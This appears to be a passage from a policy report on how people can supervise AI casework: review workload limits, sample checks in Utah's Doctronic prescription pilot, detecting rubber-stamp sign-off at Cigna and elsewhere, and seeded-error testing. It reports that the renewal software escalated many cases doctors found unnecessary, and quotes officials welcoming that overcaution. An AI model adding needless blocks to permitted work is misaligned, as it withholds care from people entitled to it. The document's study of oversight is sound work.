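American law sets a stricter limit for cervical screening. A technician may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes each. Part-time screeners get a proportionally lower limit. The laboratory must also set a personal limit for each technician based on their performance and reassess it at least every six months, and it may not treat 100 as a target.

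Congress acted in 1988 after the *Wall Street Journal* exposed laboratories where overworked technicians, some of them paid by the slide, missed cancers. Hurrying was clearly dangerous, but no experiment had shown that accuracy begins to drop after 100 slides in a day. The American Society of Cytopathology has since recommended that technicians average no more than 70 a day.

Technicians could evade a daily limit by taking a second job, so the rules count all the slides a technician examines, in any laboratory, and require laboratories to keep records of slides and hours. The rules still rely on technicians to report work done elsewhere. A count also cannot show whether someone looked carefully at each slide, which is one reason laboratories must rescreen some of the slides that technicians have passed as normal.

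#### Slides that a machine has preselected

Since the 2000s, imaging systems have scanned slides and shown the technician the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. One widely used system picks 22 areas. If they all look normal, the technician can pass the slide without looking at the rest; otherwise, they must examine the whole slide.

In 2010, the Food and Drug Administration clarified how laboratories should count this work. A slide counts as half if the technician examines only the selected areas, as one if it gets only a full examination, and as one and a half if it gets both. A technician could therefore pass up to 200 slides a day on the selected areas alone, at 2.4 minutes each. If 20% also needed a full examination, the average slide would count as 0.7 and the daily limit would be about 142 slides.

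This is probably the closest existing precedent for machine casework. The regulators recognised that software can shorten a review, but they counted the remaining work and gave difficult slides more weight. The weights are rough. Elsheikh and colleagues reported in 2010 that technicians using one of these systems were significantly less accurate when they screened more than 100 slides a day, although the half-slide rule can allow 200.

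The weights also give a laboratory in a hurry a reason to want fewer full examinations, because sending a slide for one triples its count from a half to one and a half. A similar rule for caseworkers could discourage them from opening the original documents. To prevent that, an employer would have to leave spare time in the day for reading them and avoid paying by the case.

### Minutes, cases or consequences?

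A limit on the number of cases is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can count files. But some cases take far more work than others. Naito compares a patent application with three claims and ten pages to one with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 cited references. The difference matters more if AI settles the simple cases alone and leaves the hard ones to the caseworker. A caseworker who could supervise 60 mixed cases a day may manage only 20 hard ones, so a limit based on last year's mixture would be too high.

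A minimum number of minutes per case comes closer to what the patent evidence suggests reviewers need. It would stop an office from giving ten people the work of 45. However, a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, and forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets in Wolfe's experiments. A fixed minimum would also penalise the use of a good tool like the one in Los Angeles, which made review both faster and more accurate. Minutes per case are therefore better for planning staff numbers than for proving that someone supervised a particular case.

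A limit based on consequences would cap the potential harm that depends on one person's attention. This fits the economics best, because the time worth spending on a case rises with the harm a missed error would do. But it requires ranking cases by harm, and a firm with an interest in speed will be inclined to rank its own as minor, so the regulator or professional body would have to set the categories.

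When a professional reviews casework before release, the most workable limit would probably be based on review time, with more minutes allowed for cases with more serious consequences. If a reviewer had six hours, and routine letters needed 2 minutes each, contested claims 15 and deportation cases 60, the reviewer could take 60 letters, eight claims and two deportation cases. These figures are invented. An office should get its own by measuring the share of errors reviewers catch at different speeds, and should measure again whenever the software or the mix of cases changes.

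Systems that act while a professional watches need a separate limit on how many run at once, as in anaesthesia. Suppose each AI agent needs its supervisor 5% of the time, at random. With four agents, the chance that two or more need the supervisor at any given moment is 1.4%. With 20, it is 26%. In practice the chance could be much higher, because a software fault or a change in the law can make every agent need the supervisor in the same minute, just as operating rooms all start work at the same hour. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, similarly warns of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". If waiting is safe, an office can reduce the danger by making agents stop until the supervisor is free. This is acceptable for a debt claim with a week left to file, but not for a patient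 under anaesthetic.

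## When can checking a sample replace checking every case?

An office with too few reviewers can check some cases thoroughly instead of hurrying through them all. The other cases then get no protection. If a service renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, ten of them wrongly, and doctors carefully check a random 10% of the renewals, they will never see about nine of the ten errors. If they instead hurried through every renewal and caught only 40% of the errors, they would still correct four.

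Sampling can do better in the long run if it reveals what is wrong with the machine. Suppose a single fault causes eight of those ten errors. Once a careful check finds the fault and someone repairs it, eight fewer patients a month receive a wrong prescription. The case for sampling therefore depends on how soon it would reveal a fault and how much harm the fault would do before then.

Philip Young once planned to move Garfield.Law gradually to sampling. Utah has put a similar plan into a signed agreement for its pilot with the company Doctronic. The pilot starts with full review of prescription renewals and relaxes it in stages. Some doctors oppose the pilot because they think every renewal needs clinical judgement.

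### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the process. State officials and the company signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title still calls it a draft. A patient creates an account, proves their identity through an outside verification company, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph, checks that the name matches, and searches Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

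A chatbot then interviews the patient, covering the safety checks that officials described to the medical board. It also asks about the drug's purpose, supplements, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If it finds no problem, it approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply, which goes to the patient's pharmacy after any required review.

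The software also escalates cases that contain conflicting information or fall outside the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal.

Doctronic's patients pay $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A five-minute review would use up that whole fee even if the doctor cost only $48 an hour, so Doctronic has a strong financial reason to want fewer reviews.

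### The three phases

In phase one, doctors review every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after release. In phase three, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter and examine the system's overall performance once a year.

Press accounts describe the phases differently. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and HLTH (2026), a health-technology outlet, both describe phase two as a 10% sample. Dinsmore, a law firm, reports that doctors must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

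| Account | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | Every renewal for 250 patients, before release | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, after release | 5–10% a month |
| Fierce Healthcare | Every renewal | 10% of cases | Random sampling |
| HLTH | First 250 renewals | 10% of cases | Random audits |
| Dinsmore | First 250 renewals in each drug class | About 10% at random | None described |

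The agreement is the best guide. In its April letter to the state's medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce likewise described phase two as clinician review soon after the software issues a prescription. The state's AI office must approve any amendment in writing. The office has publicly described changes to the drugs, the safety questions and the data Doctronic reports, but none to the size of the phases.

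The differences affect how much reviewers can learn from the pilot. A review of all 1,000 patients in phase two has a 63% chance of including an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases. Reviewing a 10% sample lowers that chance to 10%. Dinsmore's version would make phase one much more demanding, since the agreement's drug list has at least nine broad classes and 250 renewals in each would total at least 2,250.

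The pilot has probably moved more slowly than its designers expected. It launched in January 2026, and in July the company expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. The agreement was due to expire in late October 2026 unless the state granted its one allowed extension of up to 12 months. It is unclear whether the state granted it, or whether the pilot has left phase one since the summer.

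#### No pass mark

The Department of Commerce wrote that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" in each phase before starting the next. The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often the software approves a request and how often doctors agree with it, but sets no required scores. None of the listed benchmarks is an independently measured error rate, although Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm it learns of.

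Utah was more specific in its second agreement of this kind, with Legion, whose software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce lets Legion move to random monthly samples only after doctors have agreed with the software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

A fixed passing score stops a company from deciding afterwards that its results were good enough. But 250 requests are too few to enforce a 98% threshold reliably. Legion passes if doctors disagree with its software at most four times, and software with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about one time in eight. Reviewers who sign everything would also raise a score based on agreement.

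### Results from the first five months

Utah published Doctronic's early results in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the doctors wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 9%. A second doctor reviewed those cases, and at least one doctor thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of all the recommendations.

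Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. The margin of error depends heavily on that number. If there were 200 requests, for example, the software recommended about 144 renewals, and the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 85% to 95%.

The doctors who produced these figures worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent review.

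#### Why the second opinion raises the figure

The 97% figure is higher partly because only the disagreements got a second opinion. Of every 100 recommendations, the first doctor approved 91, and the second approved about six of the other nine. No second doctor reviewed the 91, so the second opinion could only increase agreement.

Suppose the second doctor had reviewed all 100 cases and had also approved 91. Six of those would be cases the first doctor had held back, so both doctors would have approved the other 85. The same opinions would then support a figure of 97% if one approval is enough, or 85% if both doctors must approve.

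On those assumptions, the two doctors would agree with each other in 88 cases, counting the three that both held back. This is close to the state's own finding. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the software about as often as with one another. Some of the 9% is therefore probably ordinary variation between doctors, and the second opinion was a sensible way to investigate it. But to estimate the agreement rate fairly, Doctronic would also have to send a random share of the approved cases to a second doctor.

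#### Why agreement is not correctness

Doctors judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the software had gathered, so if the interview missed something, the doctor and the software could agree on a wrong answer. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's medical board, raised this problem at a meeting in May. He warned that the software's interpretation is only as good as its information, and that patients sometimes leave out part of their medical history (Utah Medical Board, 2026).

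The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives examples. A patient who takes an antidepressant may have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder since the last prescription, which can make the drug risky. Another may have developed kidney disease. The patients' ordinary medical records would probably show these diagnoses, but Surescripts mainly shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. A patient who doesn't mention the diagnosis could get a renewal that the software classifies as appropriate and both doctors agree with.

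Disagreement isn't proof of an error either. A doctor who asks for a blood test may be too cautious. Doctronic rated the risk of each disagreement, and the ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then. This is mildly reassuring, but a patient who bleeds internally weeks after a renewal may go to hospital without anyone connecting the bleeding to Doctronic.

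Doctors thought that 31% of the software's escalations, or about 9% of all requests, were unnecessary. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. But TechTarget quotes Utah's AI office as saying that for a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome".

### How much can a clean record prove?

If doctors find no errors in 250 cases, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only software error rates above about 1.2%. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1.2%, that chance is about 5% for 250 cases. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

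| Cases checked without finding an error | Highest error rate still plausible | Chance that the cases include an error that occurs once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 5% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

The first two phases together are therefore a reasonable test for common errors but a weak one for rare errors. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 29% chance of not appearing in either phase. That chance is probably acceptable if the error is an unnecessary hay-fever tablet, but probably not if it is a blood thinner given to someone with a bleeding ulcer.

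These figures assume that the doctor recognises every error. If the doctor catches only 60% of them, finding no errors in 250 cases is compatible with an error rate as high as 2%, rather than 1.2%, and the chance of noticing the one-in-1,000 error during both phases falls from 71% to 53%.

The cases also need to be reasonably independent. Doctronic's founders say many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If a patient has an undisclosed kidney problem, three renewals for that patient may contain the same mistake, so reviewing all three reveals less than reviewing one renewal from each of three patients.

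The 250 patients in phase one also don't cover the whole service. The list has about 190 drugs, so there would be little more than one patient per drug even if patients were spread evenly, which they won't be. A good result for common blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence about a rarely requested drug.

#### Small samples every month

Phase three sets the sample as a percentage, but how much reviewers can learn from it depends mostly on the number of cases it contains. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 5% sample would contain 50. If 1% of renewals were wrong, the sample would include at least one error in only 40% of months. At 20,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would contain 1,000 cases and almost certainly include several errors. A small service would have to check a much larger share to learn as much. With 1,000 renewals a month, ten of them wrong, it would have to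 check about 260 for a 95% chance of finding an error.

A service can combine the results of several months. Six monthly samples of 50 would together have a 95% chance of including at least one error, as long as the software stayed the same. By then, about 60 patients would have received a wrong renewal, and the samples would have included only three of them on average.

Finding one error is also weak evidence of the error rate. One error in a sample of 50 cases suggests a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 0.05% or as high as 11%. Chance alone can make the measured rate jump from zero to 2% and back, so managers should be wary of a chart that shows this pattern.

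### Random, risk-weighted and triggered checks

A random sample gives every case the same chance of review. It is the simplest way to get an unbiased estimate of the error rate, and it can find problems that nobody suspected. But reviewers spend most of their time on cases where a mistake is unlikely or would do little harm.

Risk-weighted sampling checks more of the dangerous cases. Suppose 100 of a month's 1,000 prescription renewals are for blood thinners, and 3% of those and 0.5% of the others are wrong. A random sample of 50 would find 0.4 errors on average. If doctors instead checked 30 of the blood-thinner renewals and 20 of the others, they would find one error on average, and usually a more serious one.

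Supervisors who sample risky cases more heavily have to adjust the results before quoting an error rate. In a sample of 50 weighted towards blood-thinner cases, one error is a rate of 2%, but the service's overall rate is only 0.75% because those cases make up a much smaller share of its work. Risk-weighting also depends on knowing where the risks are, so the sample must include some ordinary cases.

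Utah's AI office moved toward risk-weighted review in its May memorandum. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, and the Inquirer later reported that the state had removed a drug of that kind along with several others. For three drugs that prevent clots, the office proposed asking patients about bleeding, recent operations and other medicines. A doctor would take over if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients on these drugs would start with a 30-day supply, see a doctor at about day 90 and have a doctor's review twice a year after that. The office proposed other checks for steroids and for the diuretic chlorthalidone.

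Several of these proposals require recent laboratory results. This fits poorly with the memorandum's argument that the list was already fairly safe because it excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

Triggered checks follow an event such as a complaint, a pharmacist's question or a hospital admission. Doctronic also uses a language model to review every patient interaction for signs of danger or invented information. Triggers focus review on cases more likely to be wrong, but they miss errors that neither the people involved nor the reviewing model detects.

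#### Rescreening cervical slides

American laboratories have had to combine all these methods for decades when they screen for cervical cancer. Federal rules require them to rescreen at least 10% of the cases that technicians have passed as negative. The sample must include both randomly chosen cases and cases from women with a higher than average risk of the disease. A supervisor or another suitably experienced person must rescreen these cases before the laboratory reports their results.

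When a woman's new slide shows cancer or a serious precancerous change, the laboratory must also recheck any negative slides it still has from her previous five years. If it finds a mistake that affects her current care, it must tell her doctor and correct the report.

Machine casework should copy the rule's focus on negatives. A doctor will usually examine a slide that a technician has flagged, just as a doctor sees the renewals that Doctronic escalates. Without rescreening, nobody would look again at a slide that the technician passed until the woman's next test or her first symptoms. Reviewers who can check only a few of the AI's decisions should likewise spend most of their review time on those that no professional has seen.

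Rescreening 10% of slides doesn't protect most of the women whose abnormal cells a technician missed. If a laboratory passes 10,000 slides and 20 of them are abnormal, the random part of the check will include only about two of the 20. In the 1990s, British laboratories instead gave every slide passed as normal a quick second look, often lasting a minute or two. A brief check of every case works better when errors are easy to see, but a careful check of a tenth may work better when errors take a long time to find or when the main purpose is to learn how well someone is working.

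Sampling is more informative about software than about people in one respect. A laboratory with 20 technicians has to divide its checks among 20 people with different habits and may learn little about each, whereas all of Doctronic's checks concern the same system, at least until someone changes it.

### Repeated faults and software updates

Because software repeats its mistakes, a reviewer who finds one should look for others like it, not just record one error in 50. Suppose the software fails to recognise a herbal supplement that interferes with a blood thinner. Besides correcting the patient's prescription, the doctor should search the records for everyone else who takes both and find out why the software missed it. Doctronic logs each step of its decisions, which should make such a search possible.

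Random sampling is also a slow way to find faults that affect small groups. If one patient in 200 takes the supplement, there is a 29% chance that none of the first 250 patients sampled does. A tester who suspected the problem could invent ten such patients in an afternoon, but random samples of real cases are still needed to find dangers nobody has thought of.

A clean record applies to the version of the software that doctors reviewed. Doctronic's agreement describes regular updates to its clinical guidelines and safety settings, and the use of patients' outcomes in training. Yet the phases are based on the number of patients, and the agreement doesn't restart the count when the software changes. If Doctronic changed the software after patient 1,200, the new version could enter phase three after doctors had reviewed its work on only 50 patients.

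Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", according to TechTarget, meaning that once a system is in use, its supplier may be able to make major changes with less scrutiny than at first. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, has said the company hopes to add more drugs once the system proves safe, possibly including injectable diabetes and weight-loss drugs. The pilot excludes all injectables, so its early results would be poor evidence for adding those injectable drugs.

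The tuning that Oskowitz described needs particular care. If Doctronic lowers its threshold for approval, the additional approvals will be cases that were too doubtful for the old version to approve. The 91% agreement rate came from cases that the old version did approve, so it can't show how often doctors would agree with the additional approvals.

Repeating the whole trial after every small change would be wasteful. A company can first run the new version on old cases and ask doctors to review those where the decision changes. This is a good test of how the software applies its rules, but an incomplete test of the interview. If the new version no longer asks about supplements, the old transcript will still contain the answer, so the test will miss the omission. Changes to the questions, the underlying language model or the drugs on the list therefore need fresh checks on new patients, though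 spelling corrections don't.

### Relaxing review, and restoring it

Before doctors stop reviewing every case, somebody should measure how often the software is wrong without relying on how often doctors agree with it. In Utah, doctors could interview a random sample of Doctronic's patients themselves, with the patients' full medical records, and decide on each renewal before seeing the software's answer. Even 300 such cases would be expensive, but if the doctors found no serious errors, the state could be reasonably confident that the rate of serious errors, including those caused by missing information, was no higher than 1%.

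The regulator should decide in advance what error rate it will accept and set a stricter limit where mistakes do more harm. It then makes sense to relax review one group of drugs at a time. Doctronic might move to sampling for antihistamines after a few hundred good results, while doctors still review every renewal of a blood thinner. The evidence must also come from the task being reviewed. Before the pilot, Doctronic relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

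Review after release also requires that a doctor can act before the error does much harm. A doctor who finds a mistake the same evening can call the patient and the pharmacy. If the doctor finds it in a sample a month later, a patient with a 30-day supply may have taken every tablet. Phase two is therefore safer than phase three for errors whose harm builds up slowly, but neither offers much protection if the first few doses are dangerous.

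Relaxing review can also undermine other decisions that relied on it. In May, Utah's AI office chose not to recommend requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record. It preferred that the company encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, because a strict rule would exclude people without a regular doctor. Another reason was that doctors were reviewing every renewal in phase one. That reason will no longer hold when phase one ends, so the state should reconsider the requirement then.

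#### When to go back

The state can change or cancel the pilot at any time, but it would be better to agree beforehand on what should bring back full review. One serious error should restore it for the drugs concerned until someone finds the cause. For milder errors, the regulator can set the number that triggers it. The table shows how three possible triggers would work with 50 random checks a month, if doctors recognise every error.

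| Errors in the month that restore full review | Chance of a false alarm when the error rate is an acceptable 1% | Chance of reacting when the rate has risen to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 39% | 92% |
| 2 or more | 9% | 72% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 46% |

No trigger works well with so few checks. A trigger of one would needlessly bring back full review about five times a year, while a trigger of three would miss a fivefold rise in errors more often than not in any given month. Two is a reasonable compromise, and the doctors could check another 200 cases before deciding. Full review should also return for a while after a major software update or a sudden change in the share of requests the software approves, even if the samples look good.

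A company also needs enough doctors to go back to checking every renewal. At 10,000 renewals a month and five minutes each, checking all of them takes about 830 hours a month, while checking 10% takes 83. A company staffed for 83 hours can't immediately cover 830, so it should either have extra doctors on call or stop accepting renewals until it has caught up.

A pause would be less dangerous in Utah than it sounds, because pharmacists there can already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or for the quantity last supplied. This would give most patients some time to reach a doctor, although those who used Doctronic because they had no doctor might struggle to find one within a month.

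## How can an inspector tell real supervision from a signature?

Full review and sampling both depend on professionals examining the cases they sign. A signature looks the same whether the professional spent ten minutes on the file or one second. An inspector who finds only signatures therefore cannot rule out nominal supervision, meaning sign-off that formally satisfies a rule but is unlikely to catch an error.

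### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, the American news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compared each billed test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. It sent claims that didn't match to a Cigna doctor, who could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

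Cigna called the story a gross mischaracterisation. It said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and that the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. It also said that the software simply matches codes, without algorithms or AI, and that doctors review the mismatches. Most of this is irrelevant to supervision. The doctors' job was to examine the claims the software did not pay, and the 94% figure does not show how they examined them.

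Patients sued Cigna in California. In a joint filing with the plaintiffs, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, let part of the patients' case against Cigna continue. Under the patients' plans, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that this wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. A court must assume at that stage that the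 plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, because the patients had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment.

Cigna gave evidence that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter on file. Those three offered no evidence to the contrary, so they lost the right to challenge the system.

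The case is far from a verdict. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to ask for permission to sue on behalf of a wider group. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

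### Job centres in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to place each unemployed person in one of three groups, based on 24 pieces of information. The group determined what help the person could apply for. About 30% of people went into a group for those with serious difficulties, such as chronic disease or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

Clerks had the final say, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics showing that they overrode the software in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned an override. The national audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. After the Constitutional Court ruled against the system's legal basis in 2018, the government decided to abolish it by December 2019.

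The low override rate alone doesn't prove that the clerks failed, since the software might have been right 99% of the time. The reasons they gave are more damaging, because clerks who expect to be punished for disagreeing are not free to supervise. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a study of the same system, found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how clerks oversaw it. An inspector who looks only for inattentive individuals will miss most of these influences. Deadlines, bonuses and disciplinary records may be better evidence than the case files. At Cigna, for example, a monthly scorecard showed doctors how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases.

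### Time spent and records opened

Review time is most useful for ruling supervision out. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a longer time doesn't prove that someone read it, since a file can sit open unread for eight minutes. An inspector can set a rough minimum by timing an experienced professional who reviews a few dozen cases without hurrying, and then look for reviewers whose times are consistently far below it.

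The average review time can mislead. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds each on nine cases and 37 minutes on a tenth, the average is four minutes. Inspectors therefore need to know how long the reviewer spent on each case and which cases the reviewer approved as a batch.

A time target also affects recorded review times. In early 2022, Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for a decision on whether to approve treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, an American doctors' group. A former medical director recalled colleagues protesting that they couldn't do the cases properly in that time. If nearly every review takes just under the target, the target probably determines how long reviewers spend.

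A log of the records a reviewer opened is stronger evidence. If the draft says that a tenant owes no rent and the bank statement shows otherwise, a reviewer who never opened the statement cannot have checked the point. But reviewers can open a record without reading it, so an inspector learns more by picking cases in which one particular document contradicts the draft and seeing whether the reviewer opened that document and acted on it.

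Which records a reviewer should open depends on the decision. A code and a policy might be enough to judge a chemical peel billed for cosmetic reasons. Cigna's account implies that they are enough for some cheap tests, but they were not enough for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test, which Cigna denied through PxDx. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision. The second doctor's letter referred to the records, so even a reviewer who consults the file can reach a poor decision.

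### Overrides and the error rate

The override rate means little until someone compares it with the machine's error rate. Suppose 4% of a machine's outputs are wrong and reviewers override 0.5%. In 10,000 cases that is 400 errors and 50 overrides. Even if every override corrected an error, the reviewers caught at most one error in eight. If half of the overrides changed answers that were right, they caught only one in 16. The general rule is

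catch rate ≤ override rate / error rate.

Measuring the machine's error rate requires redoing a random sample of cases and comparing the answers with its original outputs. Checking the final decisions instead would miss the errors that reviewers had already corrected.

This estimate will be uncertain. If professionals redo 300 cases and find 12 errors, the measured error rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3% to 6.9%. The highest possible catch rate is then between 7% and 22%. Even at 22%, the reviewers are missing more than three-quarters of the errors, so a sample of 300 cases is enough for an inspector to act on.

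A high override rate does not prove that supervision is good, because reviewers can raise it by rewording sentences if managers want a higher figure. Only changes that affect the substance should count. The rate can also be too low. For instance, if a clerk gets a different result by re-entering an answer instead of overriding the software, the records would show an agreement.

Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers are trained to overrule it when the evidence contradicts its score, but they accept the score about 95% of the time, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). About 8% of the women it rated at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported further harm.

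Without error rates, overriding 5% of scores is only weak evidence of better supervision than the Polish 1%. Error rates are hard to define because some women correctly scored as low risk will still come to harm. A judicial review of 98 killings found that the software had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. That is alarming, but the review covered only women who died, so it cannot show how often low scores were wrong. An inspector could check whether officers raised scores more often for women who later reported harm than for other women. Even this would understate the officers' skill if a higher score brought protection that prevented an attack. Spain announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025, according to *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The New York Times, 2025).

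### Reasons and escalations

Written reasons can show that a reviewer understood a case, but many organisations ask for them only when the reviewer disagrees. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend immigration cases for action, including deportation. According to Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained the training materials, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Lawyers it quotes say that their clients' records sometimes contain no reasons for an acceptance. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office that staff consider each recommendation and have no acceptance or rejection targets.

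Both accounts may be accurate. Even without a target, a busy official has a reason to accept if rejecting means writing a paragraph. If a review takes two minutes and the explanation another three, disagreeing takes two and a half times as long as agreeing. The simplest remedy is to require a short reason whether the official accepts or rejects, naming the fact that mattered most.

Reviewers can paste the same reason into every file, or have a language model write it. An inspector can search for repeated wording, but software can vary the wording on request. A short interview is harder to fake. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a sample of completed work and asking them to reconstruct what happened, what evidence mattered and where someone could have intervened. If a reviewer signed a refusal last week and cannot find the decisive document today, their written reason is weak evidence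 that they supervised the case. Inspectors should let reviewers use the file during the interview, because people ordinarily forget details.

Escalations can show that reviewers recognise the limits of their own knowledge. A team that handles 20,000 mixed cases and never refers one to a specialist is probably not reviewing them carefully. But a team can easily inflate its number of escalations by referring cases that any competent reviewer could settle. An inspector should read some of the escalated cases and, more importantly, some that met the firm's own criteria for escalation but were not referred.

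### Complaints and successful appeals

Appeals are attractive evidence because someone new reviews the decision. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, patients appealed 11.5% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded. The figures come from the health-policy organisation KFF, cited in Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems*.

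Insurers therefore reversed only about 9% of all the refusals. The great majority of the other refusals were never appealed, and the rest were upheld on appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we cannot assume that 80.7% of all refusals were mistaken. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sends information that the original reviewer didn't have.

Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If that was right, about 15,000 of the 300,000 denials would have been reviewed again, and the other 285,000 would not appear in the appeal statistics. Van Terheyden needed seven months to recover $350, and most people would reasonably decide that wasn't worth the effort. Appeals also rarely expose mistakes in the applicant's favour.

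An organisation can improve its appeal figures without making better decisions, for example by making the appeal form longer or by settling strong cases before a ruling. The figures can also leave out reversals that aren't classed as appeals. Cigna says that a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code and be paid automatically. If the original denial was a mistake, resubmitting corrects it, but no successful appeal is recorded. An inspector should count every denial that the organisation later reversed, whatever it called the process.

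### Planting errors on purpose

All of these figures are indirect. A more direct way to measure the catch rate is to place known mistakes (seeded errors) among the real cases and count how many the reviewers find.

Building realistic faults takes the most care. The best source is the firm's own errors, found through complaints, appeals and earlier audits. A benefits office might take a closed case in which the machine overlooked a disabled child, change the names and dates, and put the same omission into a new draft. The planted faults should include every important kind of error, especially omissions. If a tester plants only misspelled names and wrong totals, the firm will learn little from the reviewers' high scores. Two experts who didn't build the case should confirm that the fault is real and that a careful reviewer could find it in the file.

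A planted error is safest in an invented case that arrives through the normal queue. The case must look ordinary, because reviewers will soon notice if every test client was born on 1 January. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. Somebody outside the team should keep the list of invented cases and their errors.

The system must withdraw each planted case before it can do harm. The surest method is a technical block that stops anything in the case from reaching a court, a pharmacy or a bank account, whatever the reviewer decides. A good reviewer may phone the client, so testers also need someone ready to answer. Planting a fault in a real client's draft is riskier. Testers should do this only where a short delay is harmless, and the correct draft must replace the altered one before release.

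A reviewer gets credit for catching the error only if they correct it or escalate the case because of it. Sending the file back for another reason, such as a missing postcode, doesn't count. Testers should also include some sound drafts, so that a reviewer who rejects everything cannot get a perfect score.

If reviewers catch 30 of 40 seeded errors, their catch rate is 75%, but with 40 tests the 95% interval runs from roughly 60% to 86%. If the regulator's minimum were 70%, this result would neither prove nor disprove compliance. Narrowing the margin to about five points either way would take nearly 300 tests.

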